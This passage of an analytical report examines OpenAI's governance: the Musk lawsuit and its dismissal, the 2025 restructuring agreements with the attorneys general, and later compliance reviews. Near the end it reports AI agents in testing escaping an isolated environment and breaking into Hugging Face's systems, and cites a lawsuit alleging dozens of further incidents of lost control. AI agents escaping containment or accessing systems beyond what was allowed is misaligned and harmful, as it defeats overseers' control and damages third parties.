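The talks failed over who would be in charge. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They also opposed buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximize shareholders' returns did not match OpenAI's mission. Yet they admitted that the prospect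 of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions during the negotiation.

Musk replied that they should either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He was writing to an angry donor, so this is weak evidence of what he wanted. The long email from Sutskever and Brockman is better evidence, and it supports the claim that the founders distrusted a company that had to serve its shareholders, though they seem to have been more afraid of one person controlling AGI.

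Musk's lawyers later obtained Brockman's private journal and quoted it in court. On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". He called converting OpenAI without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt".

OpenAI answered with longer extracts and its own commentary. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and OpenAI says they never did. According to the notes, their favorite option was a PBC with an "appropriate control structure", but they preferred a well-funded nonprofit to quitting. This context makes it seem less likely that Brockman was planning a theft. It does not fully support OpenAI's comment that "No one ever lied to Elon", because Brockman wrote in the same entry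 that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him.

Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit, but both sets indicate that two of the founders wanted a for-profit in November 2017. A private journal is better evidence of what its author wanted than an interview or an announcement.

Brockman still argued for the nonprofit in January 2018, telling Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its fiduciary duty should be to humanity. He listed this among the ways to keep the moral high ground, which he called "our biggest tool". According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that month to an initial coin offering (a sale of cryptocurrency) that would have raised $10 billion and involved a for-profit subsidiary. He withdrew his support before the end of the month and left the board in February.

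The coalition's claim about nonprofit control is therefore well supported only from March 2019. Before then, the founders wanted to keep AGI out of the wrong hands but had not decided to do so through a controlling nonprofit.

### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk's case, through Lawrence Lessig, who also signed the coalition's letter. They quoted the Charter at length and described internal meetings and memos. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had promised staff that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that staff had understood this as part of the charitable purpose.

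Such promises matter even if they don't reveal private intent, since people may have taken jobs at OpenAI because of them. One of the twelve also called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his role in the non-disparagement agreements. If that is true, his assurances to staff are poor evidence of what he intended.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief in a footnote to her ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, because she did not find it helpful. The timing probably counted against it. On a motion to dismiss, a court asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a legal claim, so further testimony is of little use. Encode's brief, by contrast, had reached her when she was deciding whether to grant an injunction and had to consider the public interest. Musk could call the former employees as witnesses if he wanted their accounts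 in evidence.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit dismantled.

To win on the main claim, Musk had to show that his donations, which both sides now put at $38 million, had created a trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes text messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would distribute AI "widely to humanity". This exchange is the best evidence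 that the founders set out to create a pure nonprofit, but it does not show that they promised Musk it would always remain one.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He pressed Brockman on the "morally bankrupt" entry, and his side pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake in the company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his money, had supported a for-profit and demanded control of it, and had sued only after founding a competitor.

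The jury heard very little about AI safety, which was the coalition's main concern. The judge repeatedly kept the subject out and said the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, not about whether AI damages humanity. Outside the jury's presence she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit rival.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory and the final decision was the judge's, but the judge accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether there had been a breach of trust.

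Musk had three years to sue on the charitable trust claim. He filed in August 2024, and The American Bazaar gives 5 August 2021 as the cut-off for that claim and later dates for the other two. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. The coalition had listed the profit cap as still in force in April 2025, which does not support his account. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had been common knowledge since 2019. The judge had twice refused to decide without a jury whether Musk sued in time, because the facts were in dispute.

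Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that it was "a substantive one". Savitt is right that the jurors rejected Musk's timeline after three weeks of evidence. But they did not decide what the founders intended or whether anyone had broken a charitable trust, so OpenAI cannot use the verdict to show that its restructuring was lawful. Musk's delay as a donor also does not determine what an attorney general, who was not a party to the case, could have claimed.

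Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge hinted the appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. OpenAI now says on its website that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but it does not name the court, and the phrase may mean only that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

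### Why private intent may matter little

Musk needed evidence of intent because he claimed his exchanges with the other founders had created a trust. An attorney general can start from the nonprofit's articles instead. Under Delaware's plain-meaning rule, a court that found the articles' wording clear would not consider Brockman's journal or Altman's interviews.

The coalition asked for this approach. It wanted OpenAI held to the plain text and offered the founders' statements as support in case a court found the text unclear. This was risky for a group that mainly wanted continued nonprofit control, because a court could find the text clear and conclude that it lets the board choose the means.

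If a court did find the word "ensure" ambiguous, it would admit both sides' evidence, and the date of that evidence would matter. The directors adopted the present wording in April 2020. By then the nonprofit had controlled a company for a year, and Brockman had publicly explained why. The 2017 talks were about a company that never took over OpenAI's work, and the articles were worded differently then. The dates would therefore help the coalition, whose best evidence is from 2019.

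Courts also generally interpret a document by what its words would mean to a reasonable reader, not by what one of its authors privately hoped. So although the journal and the emails are the best evidence of what the founders wanted, OpenAI's public statements are probably better evidence of what its articles mean. California courts admit outside evidence more readily than Delaware's, so both the coalition's quotations and OpenAI's emails would be more likely to be admitted there.

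Even then, Brockman's explanation would show only that OpenAI's leaders thought in 2019 that control by the nonprofit was the best way to pursue the mission. The coalition would still have to prove that the articles those leaders adopted a year later stopped future directors from choosing another way.

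## What the attorneys general obtained, and how it has held

On 5 May 2025, about two weeks after the coalition published its letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The rest of the plan did not change, and the company would become a PBC with ordinary shares. OpenAI made clear that it would also remove the profit caps.

The coalition wrote to both attorneys general again on 12 May because the announcement left many of its concerns open. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit had what the coalition calls management-level control, so its board could refuse a decision before anyone acted on it. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would run the company. It could replace directors who made a bad decision, but usually only afterwards.

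### Subpoenas to the critics

While the attorneys general were negotiating, OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk case sent subpoenas to several of the company's critics, including Encode. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode said publicly that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena for him to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether the group was coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

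A party to a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent is paying for a supposedly independent brief. But SB 53 had nothing to do with Musk's donations or the restructuring, so asking about it made the subpoena look like pressure on a critic.

### The restructuring agreements

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a similar Statement of No Objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan".

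Under the California agreement, the nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares with a vote on directors.

The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. Its directors still balance that mission against other interests on most matters, but on "safety and security issues" they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. For these decisions, the agreement restores the duty that Encode had warned would disappear.

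The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

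These are real powers, but OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security". The committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution and the contract with the PBC, neither of which is public. Holding back a dangerous model is clearly a safety decision, but lobbying against a safety law may not be. The coalition regretted that the agreements did not explicitly cover lobbying.

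The nonprofit's control over the PBC's board is also weaker than it first appears. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to shares, the nonprofit's 26% cannot block a removal alone, but outvoting it would take about nine in ten of the remaining shares. A more immediate problem was that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the same people would be appointing and supervising themselves.

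The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N shares. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. He has no veto, but he would have time to go to court and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

Bonta gained a contract he can enforce, which he lacked under the old structure. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over it, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. His promise not to object also depended on the information OpenAI gave him being complete and accurate.

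### Compared with the old structure and the 2024 plan

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit controls the company's management | The nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's powers | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them |
| Safety decisions | The mission comes first, as in all decisions | Directors balance the mission against other interests | Directors consider only the mission, and the nonprofit's committee can halt releases |
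| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No right beyond safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| The Charter | In force | Not mentioned | The PBC must publish it as the principles it will use |
| Profit cap | In force, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Removed, with shares and a warrant for the nonprofit |

The outcome is weakest on AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI was free not to sell it. That exclusion is gone. The coalition called this "a poignant loss", but accepted that a company hoping to sell shares to the public would have struggled to leave AGI with a charity.

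The Charter's status is less clear. A lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions", and by keeping it OpenAI renewed its promise to stop competing with a safer project in some circumstances. But the coalition acknowledges that the promise does not legally bind the PBC, because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

### What the nonprofit's stake is worth

In January 2025, the press reported that the nonprofit would receive shares worth about $30 billion. Investors had last valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and it was seeking new investment at a valuation of $340 billion, so those shares would have been between 9% and 19% of the company. In October the nonprofit received 26%, worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion.

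Part of that increase came from OpenAI's growth. At a $500 billion valuation, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger percentage added between $35 billion and $85 billion.

The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but has not disclosed the amount. It says the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

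Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2%, plus a right to everything above the profit caps. It now does much better if OpenAI is an ordinary commercial success, but probably worse if AGI makes almost unlimited profits, which is the case the caps were designed for. The undisclosed terms of the warrant make this hard to calculate. The coalition also worried that a tenfold target would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when its committee should be cautious.

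### The critics' verdicts

The coalition concluded that the outcome was "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. This seems right, because the nonprofit lost its authority over most of the business but kept it, at least on paper, in the areas where the coalition thought it mattered most.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked for much more. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a proposed $100 billion stake for the nonprofit and argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. After the agreements, Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. EyesOnOpenAI, the alliance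 of California groups behind the petition of April 2025, had wanted independent nonprofits to take over the charity's assets, but the agreements left those assets with OpenAI's own board.

Weissman doubts that the directors will use whatever powers they have, and that objection is hard to answer with a legal document. The coalition partly agreed, warning that the power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if directors who sat on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC.

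### How much the letter changed

Both offices began their work long before the letter. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half", which puts its start around the spring of 2024. Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the May 2025 reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and does not mention the letter.

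OpenAI's account is similar. Its chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states, according to another article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In May OpenAI had also said that it had listened to civic leaders, who could include both the coalition and the petitioners. But OpenAI was already considering a version of the eventual solution two months before the letter, possibly with another motive. The coalition itself cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI might give the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

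The letter may have had more influence on the terms. The agreements deal with several of the safeguards in the coalition's April table, including an independent board majority and the stop-and-assist commitment, on which OpenAI had been silent. But the coalition had taken those safeguards from OpenAI's own public statements, so the attorneys general could have found them on their own. The letter probably added public pressure and a useful list of demands to a negotiation already under way.

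### The committee's record

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

The committee's delays of models are the kind of evidence Weissman said did not exist. The evidence is thin, though, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. The committee had its powers from September 2024, so some delays may predate the agreements.

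Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the PBC "ensures safety" and the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role, but the coalition was right to notice that he left it out.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI has not said what the committee knew beforehand, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

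### The coalition's findings on compliance

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's conduct against 20 commitments in the agreements:

| Finding | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The coalition found no definite breach. It presumed OpenAI was meeting eight commitments, in most cases only because there was no public sign of a violation.

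One of the three possible breaches concerns the directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The coalition relied mainly on the Hugging Face incident. That incident suggests poor safety practice, but it cannot show what the directors considered, because directors who considered only the mission could also have failed to prevent it.

Another concerns resources. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it supervise the PBC, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. This is a serious practical weakness because the committee's members are part-time directors. But the PBC has to supply only the resources the nonprofit reasonably requests, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. If the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit may be at fault for not asking for more.

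The last concerns the promise of an independent majority on the PBC's board. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, but by the coalition's count six of the nine directors, including him, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreement lets the board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment, so a breach would be hard to prove.

The coalition also criticized the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the new structure. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework, and it paused some work on its Astra models until it had stronger safeguards. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that in late September OpenAI held back a new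 Astra model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. OpenAI was evidently willing to delay a product for safety, though it is unclear whether the committee asked it to.

The nonprofit has been slow to make grants. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, roughly 0.5% of its stake, which the coalition estimated was then worth about $190 billion. The law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year.

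### Christiano's appointment and the Report Card

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, days after the coalition complained that OpenAI had not done so, the company appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former employee. He had the expertise the coalition had asked for, and his appointment came seven weeks before the deadline.

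*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that appeared around the agreements' first anniversary, describes the appointment as a last-minute step that met the minimum requirement "but not the intent". "Last-minute" is unfair, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It is unclear who published the site. It seems to come from a different group of campaigners, since it refers to its own May 2026 letter to Bonta and describes Not For Private Gain as an outside watchdog.

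The site's strongest evidence concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo is not an OpenAI employee, so the PBC's board could still classify him as independent.

*OpenAI Report Card* also claims that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring, while the coalition found the mission unchanged, but they are describing different texts. OpenAI has dropped "safely" from the mission statement it gives the Internal Revenue Service, but the agreements protect the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which has opened with the AGI wording since 2020. OpenAI (2026) used the same wording in its policy agenda that June. The coalition is therefore right about the legal purpose,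 and the change the Report Card describes did not alter the directors' duties.

### The annual report, the share offering and California's lawsuit

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether one has since. The coalition wanted the report to cover the committee's use of its powers, the committee's staffing, and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment.

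OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June it disclosed that it had filed confidential papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but had not decided on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. In May, Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported that ten state attorneys general had asked the SEC to examine the offering closely because of Altman's personal investments.

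The nonprofit could keep control after a share offering, because it would keep its Class N shares unless it agreed to give them up. But the offering would add shareholders who care about the share price, and the coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee would also keep its contractual rights.

Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC. Bonta alleges that they misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed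 only 27. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

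No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable purpose. But if he proves his allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, the same evidence could support a claim that its directors broke the promise to consider only the mission.
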